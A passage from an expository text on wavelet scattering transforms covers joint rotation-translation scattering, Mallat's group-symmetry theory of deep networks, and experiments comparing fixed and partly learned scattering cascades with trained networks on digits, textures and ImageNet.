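The first layer of the joint transform is the usual |x ⋆ ψ_(j,θ)|(u). For each scale j, Sifre treats it as one function h(u, θ) of position and direction, instead of as a stack of separate images. A rigid motion, which is a rotation followed by a shift, moves the values of h around in this three-dimensional space. Two rigid motions combine by the rule

(v′, θ′)·(v, θ) = (v′ + r_θ′ v, θ′ + θ).

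The order of shifts and rotations matters, because a shift to the right followed by a quarter turn gives a different result from a quarter turn followed by the same shift.

Convolution has to follow the same rule. For a filter that is a product of a spatial part a(u) and an angular part b(θ), it is

(h ⋆ ab)(u, θ) = Σ_θ′ [ Σ_v h(v, θ′) a(r_(−θ′)(u − v)) ] b(θ − θ′).

The inner sum filters each direction channel in space, after rotating the filter to match the channel's direction. For example, a filter that detects a second stroke further along the line of the first must point sideways for horizontal strokes and upwards for vertical ones. The outer sum then filters across directions at each position. The transform uses wavelets for a and b, applies the modulus, and repeats the process on the result.

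This two-step form also makes the computation practical. Ignoring constant factors, a direct convolution over all positions and directions takes about 17 billion operations for a 128 by 128 image with eight directions, while filtering in space and then in angle with the fast Fourier transform takes about 2 million.

For a rigid motion g that rotates by θ, Sifre proves that the coefficients of order m change by at most

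A · (2^(−J) D + 2^(−K) |θ|) · ‖U_m x‖,

where D is the largest distance that g moves any point of the layer's support, U_m x is the layer before averaging, and 2^K is the width of the angular window. The constant A does not depend on the image or on the windows. The term with D matters because a rotation moves distant points a long way. Turning a 256 by 256 image by 10 degrees about its centre moves the corners by about 32 pixels, so a window of 32 pixels is too narrow for the bound to promise near-invariance.

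If the angular window covers all directions, rotating the image no longer moves values between channels, and each coefficient map rotates with the image. For textures, averaging over the whole image then removes the effect of the rotation. Sifre argues that the joint transform is stable to warps because every operation in it is, but does not prove a bound like Mallat's.

### Texture results, and why scale is different

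Changes of scale also form a group, but wavelets along the scale index work badly. Scales range only from the pixel size to the image size, unlike directions, which repeat after half a turn. There are so few scales that nearly every filter along that index would extend past one end of the range.

Sifre therefore leaves most changes of scale to the classifier. The scattering coefficients of textures tend to follow a power law in scale, so enlarging an image multiplies them by a roughly constant factor. Taking logarithms turns this factor into an added constant, which a linear method can handle. The classifier also uses copies of each image rescaled by factors of 1, √2, 2 and 2√2. It fits an affine subspace to all the copies of the training images in each class, averages over the copies of a test image, and picks the class whose subspace is nearest to that average.

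The table gives error rates in per cent with 20 training images per class, averaged over 200 random splits. UIUCTex and UMDTex contain large rotations, changes of scale and warps. KTH-TIPS contains nine scales but no rotations.

| Version | UIUCTex | UMDTex | KTH-TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to shifts only | 20.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Joint transform | 3.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| With logarithm | 1.8 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
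| With averaging over enlarged test copies | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| With enlarged training copies as well | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The joint transform helps a great deal on the two collections with rotations and hardly at all on the one without, which is good evidence that the gain comes from the invariance and not from the extra coefficients. Built-in invariance also reduces the amount of training data needed. With five training images per class on UIUCTex, the joint transform reduces the error from 50 to 23 per cent.

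On UIUCTex, the joint transform needed the logarithm and the enlarged copies to beat the best earlier method, which had an error of 1.2 per cent. The table also has no row for the separable transform, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from handling position and direction jointly. The case for joint handling rests mainly on the example with the crosses.

A fourth collection, FMD, shows the limits of geometric invariance. It contains internet photographs grouped by material, and a single class can include very different sub-types. Two kinds of fabric, for example, usually differ by more than a rotation, an enlargement and a warp. Even with 50 training images per class, the joint transform with logarithms misclassified nearly half of the test images.

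### Symmetries that nobody specifies

In the first layer of the joint transform, the direction index labels eight separate filters. From the second layer on, the transform treats the index as a coordinate and filters along it as it does along position, which gives the channels a geometry. In the 2016 review, Mallat proposes that trained networks do this repeatedly, with symmetries learned from data.

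Let x_j(v) be a value in layer j, where v now stands for position and channel together. Suppose that a transformation ḡ of the previous layer leaves the class of the image unchanged. This transformation may be complicated and non-linear. The linear step W_j and the non-linearity ρ should turn it into a simple movement g of values from one v to another:

ρ(W_j (ḡ.x_(j−1))) ≈ g.(ρ(W_j x_(j−1))), where (g.x_j)(v) = x_j(g.v).

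The next layer can then filter along the path of this movement and average out the variation. Handling each symmetry therefore takes two layers, one to turn it into a movement and one to contract along it, so consecutive layers must be closely matched.

Musical pitch is another example. Raising a note by a semitone multiplies the frequencies of all its partials by about 1.06 but leaves its duration unchanged, so stretching the time axis cannot produce this change. With 12 narrow filters per octave, a semitone moves every partial up by about one channel. A change of pitch therefore becomes a shift along the channel index, and wavelets in time and log-frequency can linearise small changes of pitch.

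In the full framework, Mallat assumes that the group of symmetries grows with depth:

G_j = G_(j−1) ⋊ H_j, with G_0 the shifts.

Here H_j contains the symmetries that layer j adds, and ⋊ means that they combine with the earlier ones much as rotations combine with shifts. Early layers might add rotations, changes in scale or changes in the colour of the lighting. Later layers would have to add something like the differences between styles of chair. Small variations can differ from place to place, since each part of an object can turn by a slightly different angle. The filters need several widths along each coordinate of the larger group to linearise such warps of it, which makes them wavelets on that group.

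Contraction can also remove differences between classes. If a filter gives 3 for one image and −3 for another, the modulus maps both to 3, which is useful if the images belong to the same class and harmful if they do not. Suppose instead that two filters give (3, 0) for one image and (0, −3) for the other. The modulus turns these outputs into (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the distance between them is still about 4.2.

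Mallat suggests that networks preserve the boundaries between classes by sending similar images from different classes to different fibres. A fibre is a set of values that the group moves among themselves, such as one of the rings of directions. The next layer contracts distances along fibres but not between them. Standard wavelets cannot achieve this separation, because it depends on which classes the network has to distinguish, so the deeper layers in Mallat's theory use learned filters instead.

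### What is proved and what is assumed

The central theorem of the framework is conditional. If the groups grow as assumed, Mallat proves that the channels of layer j can be labelled by a symmetry h in H_j and a fibre b, and that

x_j(g, h, b) = ρ( Σ_v x_(j−1)(v) w_(j,h.b)(g⁻¹.v) ) for g in G_(j−1).

Each layer is a convolution over the whole group of the previous layer. The proof is that every output is a weighted sum of the previous layer, and moving the output along the group must move the weights in the same way. One set of weights for each h and b therefore determines all the rest.

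This theorem does not cover much of what makes the framework attractive. Mallat writes that the results for shifts "can essentially be extended" to the larger groups, but gives no proof. The joint transforms for images and sound satisfy the growth condition by design, but according to the review, networks in general need not satisfy it beyond the shifts. The claim that trained networks come close to satisfying it is a conjecture.

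The account of deep layers is more of an analogy. Images of one class, such as chairs, form a curved surface in the space of layer values, and contracting along the symmetries would flatten these surfaces for many classes at once. Mallat offers this as a possible explanation for reports that the surfaces become more regular with depth, and says the explanation involves open mathematical questions.

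### Predictions about trained networks

Some consequences can be measured. It should be possible to arrange a layer's channels so that neighbouring channels respond to slightly transformed versions of the same pattern. In the first layer, neighbouring channels would use rotated copies of one filter, which Mallat notes is commonly observed.

The theorem implies a stricter pattern in the weights. Suppose two successive layers each have 64 channels, one for each of eight patterns in each of eight directions. An ordinary convolution from one layer to the next has 64 × 64 = 4,096 small filters. If it is also a convolution over rotations, each filter depends, up to rotation, only on the two patterns and the angle between their directions. That leaves 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different filters, each appearing in eight rotated copies.

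The network's activity should show the same organisation. When the input undergoes one of the symmetries, values should move between channels by the same rule across images. If each image needed its own rule, the channels would not be coordinates in Mallat's sense.

Distances between images of the same class should also shrink from layer to layer, while different classes stay apart. This prediction is the weakest test of the framework, because any accurate classifier must bring images of the same class together by its last layer. Mallat expects the number of fibres to grow with depth, because more images come close to a class boundary as the space contracts. Individual deep channels should then become more specialised and more invariant, responding strongly to one pattern even when it changes in many ways.

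### Do the groups exist?

Nobody knows what the groups H_j are for natural image classes, and they may not exist. The transformations in a group must apply to every image and be reversible. Changing a kitchen chair into an armchair has no clear equivalent for a photograph of a dog. When a person steps in front of the chair, the change cannot be reversed because the hidden pixels are lost. Restricting the symmetries to small changes helps only partly, because many small changes can combine into a large one.

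Mallat anticipates part of this objection, calling groups and fibres "mathematical ghosts behind filters, which are never computed". Training adjusts the filters directly, so nobody has to specify a group. It only has to find filters that respond to directions in which the members of a class vary a lot, and the next layer can then reduce that variation. Mallat compares this with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data without anyone naming them beforehand.

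This reply explains how a network could benefit from symmetries that no one can write down, but it makes the framework harder to refute. If any direction of variation within a class counts as a symmetry, almost every successful network fits the description. Researchers can still test the stronger claim that the same movements between channels work for many images and that the weights repeat along them. This is easiest to check in early layers, where rotation and colour are obvious candidates for such symmetries.

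The approach is best justified when the symmetry is known in advance. For example, a molecule's energy does not change when the molecule moves or turns, and Mallat reports that simple regressions on rotation-translation scattering coefficients estimate such energies well. No comparable symmetry is known for object categories such as chairs.

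## Classification experiments with no learned filters

Handwritten digits fit the theory much better than chairs do because they vary mainly by small shifts and smooth warps. A simple classifier on scattering coefficients should therefore recognise them from few examples. Bruna and Mallat tested such a classifier on digits and textures in 2012. They used the training images only to fit the classifier and choose settings, including the width of the averaging window.

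### Removing deformations with flat spaces

One of their two classifiers follows directly from linearisation. For each class, it computes the average m of the scattering vectors of the training images. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the d directions in which the class varies most. A new image x goes to the class with the smallest value of

‖P(S_J x − m)‖,

where P deletes the components along that class's d directions. Suppose a strongly slanted 1 is 10 units from the average 1 along the direction for slant, 1 unit from it in all other directions, and 6 units from the average 7. The average 7 is nearer. But if slant is among the main directions of the 1s, and the main directions of the 7s explain little of the difference, the two distances become 1 and nearly 6, and the classifier correctly picks 1.

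This works only if one flat space fits a whole class, whereas the stability bound gives only a separate flat patch around each image. On the digit collection MNIST, the best dimension d for these spaces, selected by cross-validation (testing on held-back training images), was 5 with 300 training digits and 140 with 40,000, out of roughly 1,000 numbers per image. The 140-dimensional spaces missed only 2 per cent of the energy of digits in their own class, while the best-fitting space from a wrong class missed about four times as much. At least for digits, the patches around different images in a class therefore line up well enough for a linear method.

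The other classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. It can draw a curved boundary between classes, but it usually needs more examples to draw one well.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has up to 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Windowed Fourier" means Fourier amplitudes computed in windows 8 pixels wide.

| Training digits | Pixels, PCA | Windowed Fourier, PCA | Order 1, PCA | Order 2, PCA | Order 2, SVM | Convolutional network |
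|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 7.35 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.74 | 2.35 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 4.9 | 2.34 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 4.55 | 2.24 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 | 4.25 | 1.92 | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With 300 training digits, about 30 per class, scattering clearly did better, misclassifying 470 test digits to the convolutional network's 718. With 60,000, the counts were 43 and 53, a gap that chance alone could produce, so its advantage there is doubtful. The comparison also left out the common technique of adding warped copies of the training digits, which would have trained the network on the same deformations that scattering handles by design.

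With the PCA classifier and 300 training digits, discarding the phase in small windows cuts the error from 14.5 to 7.35 per cent. Wavelets reduce it to 5.7 per cent, and adding the second order reduces it to 4.7. Most of the gain at this size therefore comes from ignoring small shifts, which doesn't require wavelets. Bruna and Mallat report that the second order reduces errors by about 30 per cent, but with the PCA classifier the reduction ranged from 2 per cent with 1,000 digits to 48 per cent with 60,000. Adding a third order made little difference.

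On USPS, a smaller collection of digits from the US Postal Service, the PCA classifier had an error rate of 2.6 per cent, or 2.3 per cent with a different normalisation of the coefficients. The best earlier method used tangent distance, which compares two images after allowing for small known transformations of each, and had an error rate of 2.4 per cent. The difference between 2.3 and 2.4 per cent is about two of the 2,007 test images.

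### Rotated digits and textures

On a harder version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, scattering with the PCA classifier had an error rate of 4.4 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for a convolutional network. The dataset had 12,000 training and 50,000 test digits. This scattering transform is not invariant to rotation, so the classifier had to delete more directions per class, which also removes differences between classes. First-order coefficients alone, which contain fewer of these differences, had an error rate of 8 per cent.

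Bruna and Mallat also tested rotation and changes of size separately, using 1,000 training digits per class and leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. Rescaling the digits at random by factors between 0.71 and 1.41 raised the error only slightly, from 0.8 per cent on unaltered digits to 1 per cent. Large random rotations raised it to 3.3 per cent, and rotation and rescaling together raised it to 5.5 per cent.

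The texture experiments used CUReT, which has photographs of 61 materials in different poses and lighting. With 46 training images per class and a window as wide as the image, the PCA classifier had an error rate of 0.2 per cent, averaged over ten random splits. First-order coefficients alone gave 0.5 per cent, and the best previously published method listed for comparison had 1.53 per cent. But the same classifier had an error rate of only 1 per cent on a plain Fourier spectrum, so the test is not very demanding. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* leaves CUReT out of its 2026 experiments because fixed scattering does too well on it to leave room for improvement.

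### Photographs of objects

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dogs and ships. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) reports tests of scattering on CIFAR-10 and on larger photographs from Caltech-101. The method applies wavelets across the direction channels but does not average over direction, because objects in photographs are usually upright. It then takes logarithms of the coefficients, uses the labels to select the most predictive ones (about 2,000 for CIFAR-10), and trains an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

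| Version | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Order 2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| With wavelets across directions | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| With selected coefficients as well | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Supervised convolutional network, 2014 | 91.4 | 91.8 |

The window for CIFAR-10 was 8 pixels wide. Adding the second-order coefficients removed 28 per cent of the errors, although those coefficients hold only about 1.5 per cent of a typical photograph's energy at that width.

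On CIFAR-10, scattering did about as well as the best methods that learned features without labels, which reached 82 to 83 per cent accuracy. The choice of filters matters, since a convolutional network with random filters reached only 53.2 per cent on greyscale versions of the images. Oyallon and Mallat say that colour adds at most 10 points to this score.

Networks trained with labels were well ahead and kept improving. In 2017, Oyallon listed one with 96.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best scattering result at the time was 84.7 per cent, using a small neural network with three fully connected layers as the classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, scattering reached 56.8 per cent. The best network in the comparison was 9 percentage points ahead in 2014 and 24 points ahead in 2017.

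The choice of classifier also affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a linear SVM reached 78.4 per cent and one with a Gaussian kernel reached 81.5 per cent on the same scattering coefficients. Oyallon infers that scattering had not linearised all the variation that matters. On Caltech-101, however, the linear SVM did slightly better, reaching 75.6 per cent while the Gaussian SVM reached 74.5 per cent.

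*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that adding a third wavelet layer did not reduce errors on the Caltech photographs, and suggests that filters from the third layer on have to be learned.

### ImageNet

ImageNet 2012 has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, used windows of 16 pixels and got the following accuracies, in per cent.

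| Representation | Classifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Scattering | Neural network with two hidden layers | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| AlexNet (2012), learned filters | Neural network with two hidden layers | 56.5 | 79.1 |

AlexNet made deep learning dominant in image recognition. It was seven years old when Zarka and colleagues wrote in 2019, and the much deeper ResNet-152 had a top-5 accuracy of 94.1 per cent. Learned networks have since passed 90 per cent top-1 accuracy, helped by far larger training sets.

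Scattering also performed worse than an older method that did not use a deep network. In 2011, SIFT descriptors combined with Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of an image's descriptors, reached 74.3 per cent top-5 accuracy by averaging several models. The Fisher vectors probably explain the advantage, because they encode which local patterns recur across images. Better geometry does not explain it, since SIFT is nearly equivalent to first-order scattering.

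### Why objects are harder than digits

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes of very small images, and their training sets are similar in size, with 60,000 and 50,000 images respectively. Scattering and the convolutional network had almost the same error rate on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the error rate was 17.7 per cent for scattering and 8.2 per cent for the 2014 network. The amount of training data can hardly explain why the gap is so much larger on CIFAR-10, so the cause must be mostly in what the images show.

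Scattering works better on digits and textures than on photographs of objects, which Zarka and colleagues attribute to the kind of variation within each class. Most variation in digits and textures comes from shifts and deformations, which scattering linearises. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and no smooth warp turns one into another. Bruna and Mallat had already written in 2012 that variation in object collections such as Caltech-101 can't be approximated by the action of a finite group.

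Some of the gap may still come from symmetries that one could list. Oyallon and Mallat note that their transform, unlike learned networks, never combines colour channels or scales. They consider it easy to build a scattering transform for another group but hard to find out which groups matter. The only such extension they tested, wavelets across directions, added just 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, so it is doubtful that one or two more known groups would close the gap.

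The near-equal scores on MNIST don't show that the convolutional network worked like scattering. Tangent distance, which uses no cascade of filters, also came within a few test images of scattering on USPS. The low score on ImageNet isn't evidence against scattering as a model of the early layers, since a trained network could begin with something similar and get its higher accuracy from later layers.

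### Tests with few labels since 2020

Fixed filters are most useful when filters are hard to learn, as in differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) compared convolutional networks trained this way with a linear classifier on scattering coefficients. On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier matched the networks' best accuracy of 66.2 per cent with a privacy budget of 2.6 instead of 7.53, where a smaller budget means stronger privacy. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) found that features from a pretrained network worked better still, so the advantage of fixed filters held only over filters learned from scratch under noise.

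More recent tests on small datasets have given similar results. *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups* (2025) reports up to 97.08 per cent accuracy on 2,400 MNIST test digits with an SVM, against 92 per cent on the original images. The corresponding figures for Bruna and Mallat's SVM, with 1,000 training digits, were 97.4 and 91.8 per cent. In the 2026 texture experiments, fixed scattering was only a baseline. A version that started from the wavelets and adjusted them did better when labels were very scarce, which suggests that wavelets are a useful starting point but need not stay fixed.

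Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, propose fixed scattering as a baseline for judging how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. They feed the scattering coefficients to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a number with an error bar. The error bar widens for images whose coefficients are unlike those in the training set. Because the filters are not learned, they cannot overfit the training images, which should help when the test images come from a different source.

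The experiments used 1,000 training and 250 test images per task. One task was to count the pixels that belong to cell nuclei in tissue images from a different institution. Another was to estimate household wealth from satellite images of African countries absent from the training set. The comparison models were the same Gaussian process applied to features from two pretrained networks, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, and an ensemble of five small networks trained end to end. Lower is better for every score in the table. The uncertainty score (negative log likelihood) heavily penalises confident mistakes.

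| Method | Nuclei: error | Nuclei: uncertainty score | Wealth: error | Wealth: uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 392 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 513 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 Base | 447 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Five networks trained end to end | 475 | 11.00 | 0.63 | 7.77 |

Scattering had the lowest error on the nuclei task, though its lead over DINOv2 was within the statistical noise. It did worse than both pretrained networks on the wealth task. This resembles the earlier division between textures and objects, since stained tissue is close to a texture, but two tasks are weak evidence. In a separate search for molecules with a desired property, scattering did about as well as Uni-Mol, a pretrained network designed for molecules.

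Fichera and colleagues write that every method with a Gaussian process drastically outperformed the five combined networks on all metrics. Their results support this for the uncertainty score but not for the error. The five networks had lower error than ConvNeXt on the nuclei task and slightly lower error than scattering on the wealth task. They also report only the best configuration of each method. On a third task, measuring skin lesions, results with scattering depended strongly on the window width and on whether they imposed rotation invariance, and the fit to the training data did not reliably show which settings would work best. A user with no labelled images from the new location might therefore get worse results than those published.

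The good uncertainty scores also come more from the Gaussian process than from the wavelets. When Fichera and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five small neural networks using the same kind of scattering coefficients, the error on skin lesions fell slightly, from 543 to 512, but the uncertainty score worsened from 1.34 to 18.6.

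## Experiments that add learning to the cascade one part at a time

On ImageNet, a linear classifier on fixed scattering coefficients labels about 27 per cent of images correctly, whereas an 18-layer learned network labels about 70 per cent correctly. The two differ in their filters, their non-linearity and the way they combine channels, so it is unclear from the gap alone which difference matters. To find out, researchers have replaced fixed parts of the cascade with learned ones, one part at a time, and measured the accuracy again. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and few change only one thing.

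### Learned layers after fixed scattering

The smallest change keeps the cascade fixed and trains more layers after it. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) did this in two ways in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*. In the more restrictive version, a scattering transform with 16-pixel windows turns a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 1,251 coefficients each. Three learned layers of 1×1 convolutions then recombine the coefficients at each position, using the same weights everywhere and no input from neighbouring positions. Only the fully connected layers at the end combine different parts of the image.

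On raw greyscale pixels, 1×1 layers could only relabel brightness levels, so all the information about shape within a window comes from the wavelets. The network reached 57.0 per cent top-1 and 79.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 56.9 and 80.1 per cent for AlexNet. A similar classifier without the three 1×1 layers had reached 42.0 per cent top-1, so recombining channels added roughly 15 points. Surprisingly, the network matched AlexNet without combining anything more than 16 pixels apart until its last few layers.

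The recombined coefficients were also useful on other images. On Caltech-101, a linear classifier reached 62.8 per cent accuracy with the raw scattering coefficients, and 76.5, 80.1 and 82.9 per cent with the outputs of the first, second and third learned layers. The first layer produced most of the gain, largely by averaging over neighbouring directions.

In the other version, Oyallon and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network in which each block adds its input to its output. A 10-layer ResNet on scattering coefficients with 8-pixel windows had a top-5 error of 11.4 per cent on ImageNet. An 18-layer ResNet on pixels, with about as many weights and the same training procedure, had an error of 11.1 per cent. Fixed wavelets can thus replace the early layers of a network of this size with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the comparison doesn't include a 10-layer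 ResNet on pixels, so we cannot tell how much of the result is due to the wavelets and how much to ten learned layers being nearly as good as eighteen.

Fixed early layers should help most when there are few training images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a wide residual network trained on pixels and a shorter one trained on scattering coefficients. The last two columns come from *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), which repeated the comparison. In the bottom row, the 2017 network trained on scattering coefficients is also wider than the one trained on pixels.

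| Training images | Pixels, 2017 | Scattering, 2017 | Pixels, 2021 | Scattering, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| 500 | 46.5 | 54.7 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 | 92.3 |

With 500 training images, scattering gave an 8-point advantage in 2017 but none in 2021, when it helped only with 100 images. The later experiment trained on more heavily altered copies of each image. This probably explains much of the difference, because a network learns from altered copies some of the invariance that the wavelets supply. With the full training set, the fixed layers lowered the score by 2.6 points in 2017 and about 4.5 in 2021.

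### Training the shape of the wavelets

The wavelets themselves may be poorly suited to photographs. *Parametric Scattering Networks* tests this by letting training adjust four numbers for each Morlet wavelet: its direction, its frequency, the width of its bump and how elongated the bump is. Two scales and eight directions give 16 wavelets, so they add only 64 numbers to train, compared with about 155,000 in the linear classifier that follows.

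The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, always with a linear classifier.

| Wavelets | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 36.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| Standard, then trained | 37.8 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 69.6 |
| Random, fixed | 29.8 | 41.9 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Random, then trained | 34.8 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 69.4 |
| Standard, every pixel trained | 32.3 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 64.5 |

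Training the standard wavelets removed about 12 per cent of the errors on the full dataset. Wavelets that started with random settings did as well when trained on all 50,000 images, but not on fewer. Training every pixel of every filter gave worse results than no training, even on the full dataset. The Morlet formula therefore seems to be a useful restriction, while the standard spacing of scales and directions is a good starting point that training can improve.

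The labels contributed little to this improvement. Training without labels, only to give two altered copies of an image similar coefficients, still raised accuracy on the full dataset to 68.5 per cent.

Training made the wavelets more selective for direction on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays, perhaps because edges matter more for recognising objects, but less selective on the texture collection KTH-TIPS2. The wavelets moved furthest from their initial values on KTH-TIPS2, yet the accuracy of the linear classifier hardly changed (66.2 per cent before training them and 66.1 after), so a large change in the filters is not evidence that the change was useful.

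Training the wavelets did not visibly damage stability. *Parametric Scattering Networks* compared the coefficients of a chest X-ray before and after small rotations, shears and changes of size, and found similar distances for the trained and standard wavelets. This comparison covers only a few simple deformations and does not establish a bound like Mallat's.

A gain of 4 points is small compared with the 27 points by which a fully learned network beat the best linear classifier in the table on the same dataset. The shape of the wavelets therefore cannot be the main reason fixed scattering performs worse than learned networks.

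### One learned dictionary

The three 1×1 layers of the 2017 network raised accuracy a lot, but nobody could say what they computed. In 2019, Zarka and colleagues replaced them with an operation that has a precise definition, a sparse code. Let β be the vector of scattering coefficients at one position, reduced to 256 numbers by a learned linear step. The code describes β as a sum of a few columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, by choosing the weights α ≥ 0 that minimise

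½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ_m α_m.

The first term penalises poor approximation, and the second penalises using many columns. Training adjusts D and λ together with the classifier, so the columns become patterns of scattering coefficients that help distinguish classes.

A short network can compute the code. Starting from α_0 = 0, each layer applies

α_n = ρ(α_(n−1) + Dᵀ(β − Dα_(n−1)) − λ_n),

where ρ is the rectifier and the threshold λ_n falls by a constant factor at each layer until it reaches λ. Each step corrects the remaining error and then sets small weights to zero. The network has twelve such layers, but they all share the one matrix D.

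With a linear classifier, the sparse code raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 26.1 to 51.6 per cent. With a classifier that has two hidden layers, accuracy rose from 42.0 to 59.2 per cent, slightly above AlexNet's 56.5 per cent with the same type of classifier. Only about 4 per cent of the 2,048 weights at each position were non-zero.

Zarka and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from having 2,048 numbers per position instead of 256. They gave the larger classifier the approximation Dα, which has only 256, and it still reached 56.9 per cent. Dα differs from β by about half of β's norm, yet using it in place of β improved accuracy by 15 points, which means that most of what the approximation discarded was variation within classes. Removing the linear step that shortens the vector, or replacing it with principal component analysis, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

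Zarka and colleagues prove that the layers converge exponentially fast if the number of non-zero weights times the largest overlap between two columns is below 1/2. For the trained dictionary this product is about 60, so the proof does not apply to it. The twelve layers still came close to the optimum, with a relative squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard algorithms after the same number of steps. When training could also choose a separate matrix in place of Dᵀ, accuracy rose by 3.6 points to 62.8 per cent, but the output no longer solved the minimisation problem, so the theory of sparse codes does not describe the computation that produced the gain.

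### Learned mixing between the wavelet layers

In the experiments so far, the learned parts act after the cascade or reshape its filters. The channels inside the cascade still form a tree, and no step compares two branches. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) added connections between branches in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*.

The ordinary scattering transform can be written as a repeated pair of steps. The first filters every channel with fixed wavelets, in eight directions and four phases, and applies a rectifier. The second applies a fixed matrix to the channels at each position. This matrix averages over the four phases, which approximates a modulus, and drops all paths of order three and above. The experiment replaces this matrix with a learned one and leaves the spatial filters unchanged. The learned matrix must have orthonormal rows, so it can select and combine channels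 but cannot increase the norm of its input.

The next table gives error rates in per cent. All versions use a linear classifier, and the ResNet has 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 27.7 | 73.0 | 54.1 |
| Learned mixing of channels | 12.8 | 42.3 | 20.5 |
| With soft-thresholding as well | 8.0 | 31.4 | 11.6 |
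| With a thresholded rectifier instead | 7.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 |
| ResNet | 8.8 | 30.2 | 10.9 |

Learned mixing more than halves the error on CIFAR-10 and the top-5 error on ImageNet, and it cuts the ImageNet top-1 error by 42 per cent. This is the largest gain from any single substitution, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The learned version also has more wavelet layers (four instead of three on CIFAR-10, and six instead of four on ImageNet), so its windows are wider. The total numbers of weights are close, at 25.9 and 27.6 million on ImageNet, because the fixed version needs a very large linear classifier, so extra weights do not explain the gain.

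It also matters where the mixing happens. The 2017 network, with three 1×1 layers after the cascade and a classifier with hidden layers, had a top-5 error of 20.4 per cent. Placing the mixing between the wavelet layers gives the same error with a linear classifier.

The last two scattering versions add a second learned step at every layer. It expands the channels into a longer vector, applies a threshold and maps the result back. One version uses soft-thresholding with threshold λ, which sets numbers between −λ and λ to zero and moves all others towards zero by λ, keeping their signs. The other uses a thresholded rectifier, which also sets negative numbers to zero. Both versions bring the error to about the level of the ResNet.

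Zarka and colleagues interpret the result with the Fisher ratio, which measures how far apart the class averages are relative to the spread within each class. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 12 for fixed scattering, 20 with learned mixing and 43 when soft-thresholding is added. They argue that the two non-linear steps have different effects, with the rectified wavelets pushing the averages apart and the thresholds then shrinking each class towards its own average. To support the claim about thresholds, they prove that if each class is a mixture of Gaussian clouds whose centres have few large coefficients, thresholding removes most of the Gaussian spread and barely moves the class averages.

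### Removing phase or removing small values

That account gives thresholding an important role, in line with a common view that networks classify well because their activity is sparse. A year later Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, tested this view by building a network without thresholds. Each layer is

x_(j+1) = |W P_j x_j|,

where P_j is a learned complex matrix that mixes the channels at each position, W applies the fixed wavelets and a low-pass filter, and the modulus is the only non-linearity. Apart from normalisation steps, nothing else happens between layers, and there are no learned biases (constants added before a non-linearity). The ImageNet network has eleven of these layers and a linear classifier. The authors call the modulus a phase collapse and the network a learned scattering network.

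On ImageNet the top-1 error was 35.9 per cent, which is much better than fixed scattering but not as good as ResNet-18. A second version passes on both the modulus and the wavelet output itself:

x_(j+1) = [ |W P_j x_j| , W P_j x_j ].

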